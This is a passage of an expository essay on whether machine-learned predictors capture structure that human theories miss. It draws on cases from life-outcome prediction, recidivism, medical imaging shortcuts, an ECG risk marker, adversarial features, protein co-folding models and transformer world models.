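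Liang's survey finds the same variety elsewhere in economics. Existing theories are nearly complete for average rates of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They are far from complete for gambles with unknown probabilities. Nobody has yet found a systematic way to tell in advance whether existing theories will be nearly complete for a given problem.

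### Where learned predictors add little

Some of the clearest disappointments come from attempts to predict people's lives. The Fragile Families study followed children in the United States from birth and recorded thousands of variables about them and their families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a challenge in which 160 teams used these records to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. On held-out data, even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark that used four variables.

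The size of an error depended strongly on which family the teams were trying to predict and only weakly on the technique they used, so many different methods predicted the same families poorly. If one technique had detected structure that the others missed, we would expect the choice of technique to matter more.

In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues followed this up with long interviews with 40 families from the study. They divide prediction error into two parts. One comes from what the records leave out, such as events after the last survey and circumstances that no questionnaire covers. The other comes from having too few examples to learn from. They conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

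A similar case comes from criminal justice, where courts in the United States have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula using only two features, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, did nearly as well as COMPAS, which they say uses 137 features. COMPAS therefore gained little from its extra information. A better program might gain more, since the performance of one commercial product is only a stand-in for the best achievable performance.

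*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared logistic regression with more flexible methods in 71 medical studies that predicted yes–no outcomes. It measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero, with a margin of uncertainty of about 0.04 either way at an AUC of 0.70. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, the flexible methods were ahead by enough to raise an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.77. Much of that apparent advantage may therefore have come from how researchers ran the comparisons.

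This review tests whether going beyond a weighted sum of the features improves on logistic regression, and in these studies it mostly did not. Logistic regression also learns its weights from data, so the review does not compare machines with doctors' rules. The result agrees with Rudin's view that small models do well on noisy tables of measurements. But the studies date from 2016 and 2017 and had a median of 1,250 patients, so they provide little evidence about newer methods trained on millions of records, or about images like the knee X-rays.

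### Where learned predictors find more

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues reported a clear gain from training a neural network to predict people's choices between pairs of gambles, which prospect theory had seemed to explain almost completely. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the data they collected covered about 13,000 choice problems, and that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

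Peterson and colleagues also trained networks that kept the form of an existing theory but learned the shape of its curves from data. A network with the form of prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities, predicted slightly better than one that didn't allow this distortion, and it also beat prospect theory with its usual equations. The unrestricted network predicted better still because it could represent the value people give to a gamble as depending on what else is on offer, which the form of prospect theory rules out.

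This does not contradict the figure of 92 per cent. The Zurich students valued 50 simple gambles one at a time, so their answers could reveal little about how people compare gambles. A rule's completeness is measured on a particular set of cases, and distinctions that made no difference in that set can matter in a wider one.

Learned predictors can also do worse than human models on unfamiliar cases. Liang describes research by Isaiah Andrews and others in which flexible predictors of risky choice beat economic models within a dataset but did worse than them when extrapolating to different gambles. Some of the finer structure the predictors had learned was evidently specific to the gambles they were trained on.

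Centaur applies the idea across psychology. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it in 2025 by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101. This dataset describes 160 psychology experiments in words and contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from their session so far. It predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks, and it also did well on some tasks it had not been trained on.

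Critics have disputed nearly every part of the interpretation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match human answers without reaching them the way humans do. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) holds that Centaur only ever performs one task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment, but accepts that it may be on the way to increasingly accurate predictions. All three objections concern whether Centaur has found the process behind the choices, not whether it predicts them, so they don't rule out that it has found finer structure.

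*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) challenges Centaur's performance more directly. Centaur predicted a person's next choice well when it could read their real earlier choices, but it behaved much less like a person when it had to generate a whole session. A model designed for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule that keeps changing, did better than Centaur at both predicting choices and generating sessions. That test was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur's simulations can still be useful on tasks close to its training data, as *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found for a variant of a familiar decision task.

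Centaur may instead continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices without using the details of the experiment. Two research groups found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or everything except those choices, although each group covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet tested fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the earlier choices but replaced the details of what participants saw, and the feedback they received, with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the models must normally use those details. The percentage may overstate how much they do, because a loss of information alone should reduce a model only to chance, and a score below chance suggests that the altered text also misled it.

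Oh and Gobet recommend a more modest use for such models: estimating the best achievable error in the completeness formula. Eight of their models, the largest more than twenty times the size of the smallest, predicted new participants in familiar experiments almost equally well. On average, they assigned a probability of about 60 per cent to the choice a person actually made. Since size made so little difference, the remaining error may be irreducible, although the models could also share a limitation of the training method. Their scores differed widely on 18 new experiments, so the estimate is reliable only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

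### When people claim to see the finer detail

Weinberger contrasts coarse human rules with detailed machine patterns, but in an older dispute it was the humans who claimed to capture more detail. Clinicians said they could take account of each patient's particular circumstances, while a statistical formula reduced each patient to a few scores. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing the two and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000 and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only a small minority of the studies.

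The clinicians drew more distinctions than the formulas but did not predict better. Their extra distinctions may often have been noise, which makes predictions worse, as the coin toss did in the invented example. A clinician who adjusts a correct estimate for reasons unconnected with the outcome would predict better by ignoring the details.

Dressel and Farid also asked people with little or no experience of criminal justice to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and they were as accurate as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was particularly large when people were not told after each answer whether they were right, which is closer to how judges work. Algorithms also did better than people when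 both had a longer list of risk factors. More detail helps only someone who can tell which parts matter, which usually takes feedback on many cases.

### What a small gap can mean

If a learned predictor barely improves on a human rule, there may be no more structure to find. The lotteries are the most convincing example, because the lookup table had about 179 answers for every gamble and reduced prospect theory's error only from 68.43 to 65.58.

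A small gap can also mean that there are too few data. In the 2019 draft of the completeness research, a lookup table built from a tenth of the imitated coin flips, or about 16 sequences per row, had an error of 0.2592, which is worse than guessing. With a fifth, the error was 0.2504, still slightly worse. From these results alone, researchers would have concluded that people's sequences were close to random, but the full data brought the error down to 0.2441. Researchers can check for this problem by adding data in stages. In the draft, going from 70 per cent of the sequences to all of them reduced the error by only 0.0007, so more data of the same kind would probably have helped little. The medical studies had much less data. Christodoulou and colleagues found a median of only eight patients with the outcome for each feature under consideration, which may be too few for a flexible method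 to show any advantage it has.

Or the records may lack the variables that matter, in which case neither a better algorithm nor more cases will help. A table with one row per gamble, for example, averages out the differences between people. Fudenberg and colleagues showed this by giving their lottery predictors a little information about each person. They sorted participants into three groups by their answers to five gambles, then predicted their answers to the other 45. The best achievable error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of people and gambles. Measured against the lower figure, the version of prospect theory that treats everyone alike would be about 73 per cent complete instead of 92.

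The Fragile Families result could have either of these last two causes. The teams had thousands of variables but only a few thousand families, a small sample for learning how the variables combine. The interviews also suggest that some of what shaped the children's lives was never recorded.

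## Separating real signal from shortcuts and artefacts

A learned predictor that beats a well-fitted human rule on held-out data is using something the rule ignores. That may be a property of the patients or molecules themselves, a shortcut, or an artefact of how people collected or processed the data. We can't tell which from the held-out score, because the held-out cases normally come from the same collection as the training cases and contain the same shortcuts and artefacts.

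Suppose researchers collect 1,000 chest X-rays of people with a disease from one hospital and 1,000 of healthy people from another, and the first hospital prints a letter in the corner of its images. A program that detects only the letter will classify every held-out image correctly. It will even satisfy the formula for finer structure, since the letter is a recorded feature and the probability of disease depends entirely on it, but the program will be useless at a third hospital.

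Researchers have four main tests for exposing such a program. Running them in the order below makes sense because the later ones require a more specific idea of what the predictor might be using.

1. Test the predictor at new sites, where local accidents should be different.
2. Remove a suspected cue, for example by covering the corner of the image, and see whether the accuracy survives.
3. Match the cases on possible confounders, which are characteristics such as age that go along with both the recorded features and the outcome. A predictor that only detects age cannot tell apart patients of the same age.
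4. Change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction follows.

### COVID-19 detectors that failed at new hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks of this kind relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed at new hospitals. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so researchers often took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. This made reliance on confounding factors likely, because the networks could separate the two groups using cues such as text markers near the edge of an image.

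A stable score at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either, because, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, a shortcut may work there too. If hospitals everywhere use portable machines to X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises the portable machine will do well at all of them without detecting anything in the lungs.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a predictor on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with networks that respond to a single cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If that cue alone separates the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can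 only find cues that somebody has thought of.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do it in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They used patients' self-reported race, which they regard as more a social category than a biological one, and included only Asian, Black and White patients.

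On held-out images from the dataset they had trained on, the networks had an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 for each group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays from other hospital systems, their AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. The networks also stayed accurate when the researchers trained them on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location, so they were not just recognising a machine that one group of patients used more often.

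Gichoya and colleagues then tried to remove the cue. They clipped the brightest parts of the images to get rid of information about bone density, and the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. They divided the images into nine squares and found that leaving out any one made little difference, while a single square was usually enough for almost full accuracy. They also applied a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad shapes and blurs the detail, and accuracy held up until the image was badly degraded. With a high-pass filter, which keeps the fine texture and removes the shapes, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

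To test for confounders, the researchers checked how well they could predict race from other information about the patients.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

When the researchers looked only at patients of similar body-mass index, the AUC from X-rays was 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients with no sign of disease, it was 0.91 to 0.95. But when they trained a network on patients chosen so that diseases were equally distributed across the racial groups, its AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding many patients, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

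The tests rule out a marker in a corner of the image and make it unlikely that the networks were inferring race from weight or illness, but they do not establish that the signal comes from the body. If a scanner's settings or software had treated some patients' images differently, the difference would probably also appear in every square and survive in the fine texture. Gichoya and colleagues reply that in two of the datasets all the patients went through the same procedures in the same locations, presumably regardless of race. But in 2024, William Lotter reported that technical settings used to take and process the images influenced predictions of race in two widely used chest X-ray datasets.

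Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and this ability transferred poorly to other institutions. They seemed to infer race indirectly, from characteristics already known to differ between racial groups in large populations. However, standard heart measurements hardly vary with race, so an ultrasound may contain less information about it than an X-ray does.

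Whatever the signal is, a network trained to find disease could use it as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which X-ray systems were more likely to wrongly class Black and female patients as healthy. They doubt that removing race from the images could prevent this, since the signal survived every reasonable attempt to filter it out. They recommend checking a system's performance separately for each group.

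### Sudden cardiac death

A study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, is a more promising case. Doctors can prevent many sudden cardiac deaths by implanting a defibrillator, a device that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and stops it with a shock. They choose patients mainly by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and treat 35 per cent or less as high risk. This rule misses most of the people who die suddenly, and two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of it never deliver a life-saving shock.

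Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, trained a neural network on ECGs from a region of Sweden, using death certificates as the training labels. Before doing any analysis, they set aside the records of 40 per cent of the patients and left them untouched until *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. According to the published *Peer Review File*, they promised the editor that they would then retrain the network once, in the same way as before, and report the results on the untouched patients without further changes. This guards against the common problem of adjusting a predictor repeatedly until it happens to suit the test data.

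The network's AUC on the untouched patients was 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard score of general cardiovascular risk. It placed 2.2 per cent of the ECGs in a high-risk group, in which 7.0 per cent were followed by sudden cardiac death within a year. For patients with a reduced ejection fraction, the rate was 4.6 per cent. Only 13.9 per cent of the network's high-risk group were known to have a reduced ejection fraction. Even among patients with a measured, normal ejection fraction, the network identified a group with a 6.4 per cent annual risk. Doctors using the old rule would have treated these patients like any others with a normal result, so this is finer structure in the sense defined earlier, if the signal is real. Only 143 of the untouched patients died suddenly, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 7.0 per cent runs from 4.9 to 9.5.

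Obermeyer and colleagues applied the network, without retraining, to patients elsewhere. In a Californian health system, it predicted diagnoses of the heart rhythms that cause sudden death with an AUC of 0.822. Its AUC for the same diagnoses in Sweden was lower, at 0.717, although it was trained on Swedish patients. The researchers suggest that American hospitals miss fewer of these rhythms because they have financial reasons to look for and record them. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely to have such a diagnosis on record.

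The most informative test used a hospital registry in Taiwan, where staff had investigated the cause of each cardiac arrest in detail. The network distinguished patients who later had an arrest caused by a faulty rhythm from other emergency patients with an AUC of 0.767. For arrests with other causes, such as lung or neurological problems, its AUC was 0.582, only a little better than guessing. The comparison works like matching on confounders. Age and general frailty should raise the risk of both kinds of arrest, so a network that only recognised poor health would have predicted both.

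A referee for *Nature* objected that neither foreign group resembled the Swedish one. The American data contained rhythm diagnoses instead of deaths, and the Taiwanese data covered only people who had come to an emergency department. The referee suggested moving these "forced" comparisons to the supplement or dropping them. The researchers agreed that the differences make the scores hard to compare but kept the results in the paper, arguing that no single measure of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Their argument is reasonable, because a shortcut that depended on how Swedish officials fill in death certificates, for example, would be unlikely to predict rhythm diagnoses in California.

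To find out what the network was responding to, they built a second network that can generate artificial ECGs, and used it to alter a real low-risk ECG step by step so that the predicted risk kept rising. Some of the changes were known signs of heart disease. One was new as far as the researchers know. In the lead called aVL, one of the twelve views in a standard ECG, the sharp downward spike at the end of the main beat disappears and the line slopes off gradually. They described this shape with two simple numbers, the average absolute change in voltage from one reading to the next and the average absolute change in those changes,

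mean |Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ| and mean |(Vₜ₊₂ − Vₜ₊₁) − (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ)|

where Vₜ is the voltage at reading t, and both averages run from the peak of the beat to its end. Low values, meaning a smoother slope, predicted sudden death in Sweden and dangerous rhythms in the United States, even after adjusting for the usual ECG measurements. In Taiwan the relationship had the same direction but was not statistically significant.

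Altering an ECG shows what the network responds to, but not what causes the deaths it predicts. The closest test of the cause comes from patients with defibrillators. If the network detects a risk of fatal rhythms, high-risk patients who have a defibrillator should die less often than expected. Their rate of sudden cardiac death was 54 per cent below the predicted rate. Doctors had chosen who received a defibrillator, so patients with and without one may have differed in other ways. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to patients with a reduced ejection fraction and found a reduction of 67.5 per cent, within the 50 to 88 per cent range reported by randomised trials. They also suggest that scar tissue scattered through the heart muscle disrupts the electrical signal. Heart scans of a small number of patients supported this explanation, but the researchers call it speculative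 and say that a randomised trial of defibrillators in high-risk patients is still needed.

### Image features that people cannot see

Unlike the new ECG shape, which is easy to see once someone points it out, some patterns that neural networks use stay invisible even to people who know they are there. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person but that a network now classifies wrongly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that the alterations contain patterns that really do help to classify images. Many researchers had taken the errors for a defect of the networks.

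They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. For a choice between two classes, with y = +1 for one and −1 for the other, they measure

usefulness = E[y · f(x)]

robust usefulness = E[min over small changes δ of y · f(x + δ)]

The first quantity is positive if the feature tends to agree with the right answer. The second is positive if the feature still tends to agree after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image. The size of a dog's ears should be useful in both senses. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that there are also many non-robust features, which are useful on ordinary images but stop agreeing with the right answer, and point to the wrong one, after a tiny change to the image.

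In their main experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and trucks. For each training photograph, they picked a new class at random, adjusted the pixels very slightly to push the network's classification towards it, and changed the label to match. A photograph now labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog to a person, while the network classified it as a cat. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

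To a person, this training set is nonsense because the labels have nothing to do with what the photographs show. If the slight alterations were meaningless too, the new network should have scored about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, but it scored 63.3 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harder version that gave each class the label of the next one, so all dogs received the same wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would mislabel every ordinary dog.

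| Training set | Score on CIFAR-10 | Score on a nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Slightly altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Slightly altered, each class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even in the last row, the scores are far above guessing. The new networks must have learned from the invisible alterations, and what they learned also applied to unaltered photographs. These patterns therefore predict held-out data. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the patterns could still include artefacts of how people took, selected or compressed the images. People can also classify most of these photographs correctly already, so invisible patterns can add little to human categories here. They would matter more in a task like predicting pain from an X-ray, where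 human categories leave a lot unexplained.

Ang Li and colleagues challenged the conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They reasoned that a real feature of the objects in an image should be useful however a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues had used only supervised learning, in which the network learns from labels. Li and colleagues trained networks without labels to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image, to fill in hidden parts of an image, or to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use to these networks, while robust features and natural images worked well across all the methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

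Their result makes it harder to regard non-robust features as properties of dogs and cats, but doesn't rule it out. Training without labels doesn't particularly favour keeping a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label, so these networks might discard such a pattern even if it is in the image and connected with the class.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already suggested in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that such features may be artefacts of how a network processes its input, rather than properties of the objects or mere errors. An artefact can still carry information. For example, the Doppler effect makes an approaching ambulance's siren sound higher than it is, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the ambulance's speed. Astronomers use the corresponding shift in light to measure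 the motion of galaxies. On this view, whether we can rely on an invisible feature depends on whether we know how it arises and when it will fail. Nobody yet knows this about the features in the relabelling experiment or the signal for race in X-rays.

### Changing the binding site of a protein

An adversarial example changes a model's prediction without changing the object in the picture. The converse test is to change the object itself in a way that should alter the outcome, and check whether the prediction changes too. This is hard with patients but easy, at least on paper, with molecules.

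In a blind 2020 competition to predict protein shapes, AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), while the next best method was off by nearly 3. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how a protein binds to other molecules, including the small molecules, or ligands, that make up most drugs. Predicting the protein and ligand together is called co-folding.

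Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position on a standard benchmark, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method. When researchers told the programs where on the protein the ligand binds, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 per cent and AutoDock Vina, a widely used program based on physical rules, reached about 60. AlphaFold 3 had therefore beaten a human generalisation by a wide margin, and Masters and colleagues wanted to know whether it had done so by learning how atoms attract and repel each other.

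The researchers tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids have side chains close to the ATP, and several have a positive charge that holds the negatively charged ATP in place. The researchers changed all eleven in three ways and used each system to make new predictions. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound.

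| Change to the eleven amino acids | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Prediction of the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the binding site |
| Replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | Same position or nearly so |
| Replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0% | Two keep ATP fully inside, two shift it but keep it near |
| Replaced by amino acids with dissimilar properties | 0% | ATP still in the original site |

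The last two rows matter most. According to the simulations, ATP would often stay in place after the change to glycine, so leaving it there is not clearly a mistake. In the other two cases the site is blocked or unfavourable to ATP, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The simulations are approximate, since they gave only a 61 per cent chance of binding for a complex known to exist, and nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory. But ATP cannot occupy a space already full of other atoms, and showing this does not require precise simulations.

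CDK2 with ATP was in the systems' training data, so they might have memorised it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with a drug-like ligand, a combination that none of the systems had been trained on. Three of the four again predicted almost the same position after every change, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom was wrong even before the changes. The researchers then made the same kinds of change in 285 complexes, using AlphaFold 3 alone. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in its original position in 42 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the change, compared with 78 per cent when the protein was unaltered.

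The systems did respond to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which makes it bulkier and removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it to its protein. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, Boltz-1 did so more slowly, and Chai-1 expelled it after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues treat Chai-1's response as correct, but in their own simulation glucose still had an 81 per cent chance of being bound with one methyl group, and the chance fell to 6 per cent only with the second. Chai-1 seems to have responded to the change but predicted its effect incorrectly. When the researchers replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partway out once it had three of these groups, and the other two systems hardly reacted.

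Much of this behaviour probably comes from the systems' inputs. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of them, like AlphaFold 2, use related sequences and known structures. Changing eleven amino acids doesn't change which proteins are the closest relatives, so a search will probably return the same sequences and structures, and the system will receive almost the same information. *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) found that predictions of the protein's own shape were similarly insensitive. Across 200 proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same structure after up to 40 per cent of the amino acids were changed, even when the changes were chosen to make the protein unstable. ESMFold, another structure predictor, was more sensitive.

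AlphaFold's success is real. Related proteins tend to have similar shapes and bind similar ligands because evolution has preserved what works, and a predictor that exploits this can be very accurate on natural proteins. The pattern becomes a shortcut when a user assumes that the system has calculated the forces between atoms and relies on its predictions for a protein that evolution never produced or for a new kind of drug.

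The standard benchmarks partly hid this dependence on familiar cases. Researchers usually train a system on structures published before a certain date and test it on later ones. But the chemist Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that laboratories often publish structures nearly identical to older ones, so the test cases are not really new. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading systems on 2,600 complexes published after the systems' training data ended, and measured how similar each complex was to that data. It concludes that the systems largely memorise ligand positions. In an early version of the study, which Walters discusses, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as similarity decreased.

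Walters also describes a study in which Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca tested co-folding systems on 16 proteins that have a main binding site and a less common one. The systems often put ligands that belong in the less common site into the main one. Walters got the same result with Boltz-1, although the correct structures were probably in its training data. The systems had followed the majority pattern, as a coarse human rule would, because they had not memorised the rare cases well enough.

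### Newer co-folding systems

Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, also estimates how tightly a ligand binds, which matters more to drug developers than its exact position. Its developers claim in *Boltz-2* that its predictions are also more physically realistic. Later evidence is mixed. Bret and colleagues found that, on a difficult set of candidate drugs, Boltz-2 distinguished molecules that bind from false positives far better than existing scoring methods. But its predictions of which molecules bind stayed the same when the researchers changed key amino acids in the binding sites, and in some cases even when they substituted a different protein. Boltz-2 must therefore have been relying at least partly on something other than the fit between ligand and protein, perhaps on which molecules tend to bind to proteins in general. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein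 Structure* (2026) finds that Boltz-2 is about as limited as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a single mutation deforms a protein, especially when the mutation has a large effect.

*Boltz-Perturb* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation of some errors. The researchers fed the true positions of the atoms into Boltz-2, and the results suggest that the system has already learned the correct ways for a ligand to bind but often fails to produce them because its outputs are too similar. Adding noise while it generates a structure is meant to make them more varied. Too little variety could explain why Boltz-2 misses a correct position, but not why Bret's changes to the protein made no difference.

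The best evidence in Boltz-2's favour concerns kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs block. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* compares its predictions with laboratory measurements, including some on mutated kinases that resist a drug. Boltz-2 correctly predicted most of the shifts caused by mutations. Its predictions of drug strength had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measurements, compared with 0.53 for a simple baseline that gave each drug its average strength, so it captured more than which drugs are generally strong. But it underestimated the strongest drugs and overestimated the weakest. Kinases are also among the most thoroughly studied drug targets, and laboratories have measured these mutations, unlike those that Masters and colleagues invented. Anyone using Boltz-2 on a less familiar protein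 would be wise to alter the binding site first and see whether the prediction changes.

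## Testing for the underlying law in worlds whose rules are known

Masters and colleagues could only estimate where ATP would go in their altered proteins. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a predictor on a world they have built, such as a simulated solar system or a board game. Since they know all the rules, they can check whether the predictor has learned them or something else that gives the same answers on familiar cases. The human law is complete in such a world, so there is no finer structure to find, and researchers can test only whether the predictor has learned that law.

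The history of astronomy shows why accurate predictions do not settle this. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who knows a planet's past positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve to predict where the planet will go. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from his laws of motion and a law of gravitation,

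F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both approaches predict a planet's path very well. But Kepler's ellipses do not tell us how strongly the Sun pulls on Mars or how a cannonball falls, and Newton's laws do. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give an older example. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy accurately predicted what people saw in the sky, but it implied that the Moon came twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others.

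Researchers usually ask whether a predictor has a world model, an internal description of the states of a domain and how they change. A state includes everything about the present that affects what can happen next. In Othello, the state is essentially the arrangement of discs on the board. For a planet and its star, it is their masses, relative position and relative velocity.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

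*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simple accuracy score can be badly misleading. It describes a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

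In a more realistic test, they generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next turn without a map. The networks trained on the shortest routes nearly always predicted a legal turn, and 97 per cent of the full routes they produced between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

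A network that had learned the street map should pass two further tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the driver has the same options after either, so the network should accept the same continuations. The researchers call this test compression. If two routes end at different intersections, some continuation must be possible after one and impossible after the other, although the difference may appear only many turns later. The 'distinction' test checks whether the network captures these differences, using precision (the share of the differences it draws that are real) and recall (the share of real differences that it draws).

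| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map would score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network for random routes was trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million and 31 million for the others. It was also larger than the one trained on plain shortest routes, but the network in the second row was the same size and still did badly. Random routes probably helped because they cover situations that an efficient driver never gets into.

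Even the network trained on random routes had no coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed one from the routes it produced, they got streets that ran in impossible directions or would have had to pass over other streets. Routes from the true map, with errors added at the network's error rate, gave a much better reconstruction, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

The faulty map mattered when there were detours. The researchers replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it fell to 8 per cent. That network's training routes averaged about 38 turns, and a 1 per cent chance per turn would put a detour in about a third of journeys of that length. About a third of journeys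 failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the journeys that had one. The network trained on random routes still completed 74 per cent of its journeys when each turn had a 75 per cent chance of being replaced.

The researchers found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed to group together most openings that lead to the same board, while one trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests.

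### The inductive bias probe

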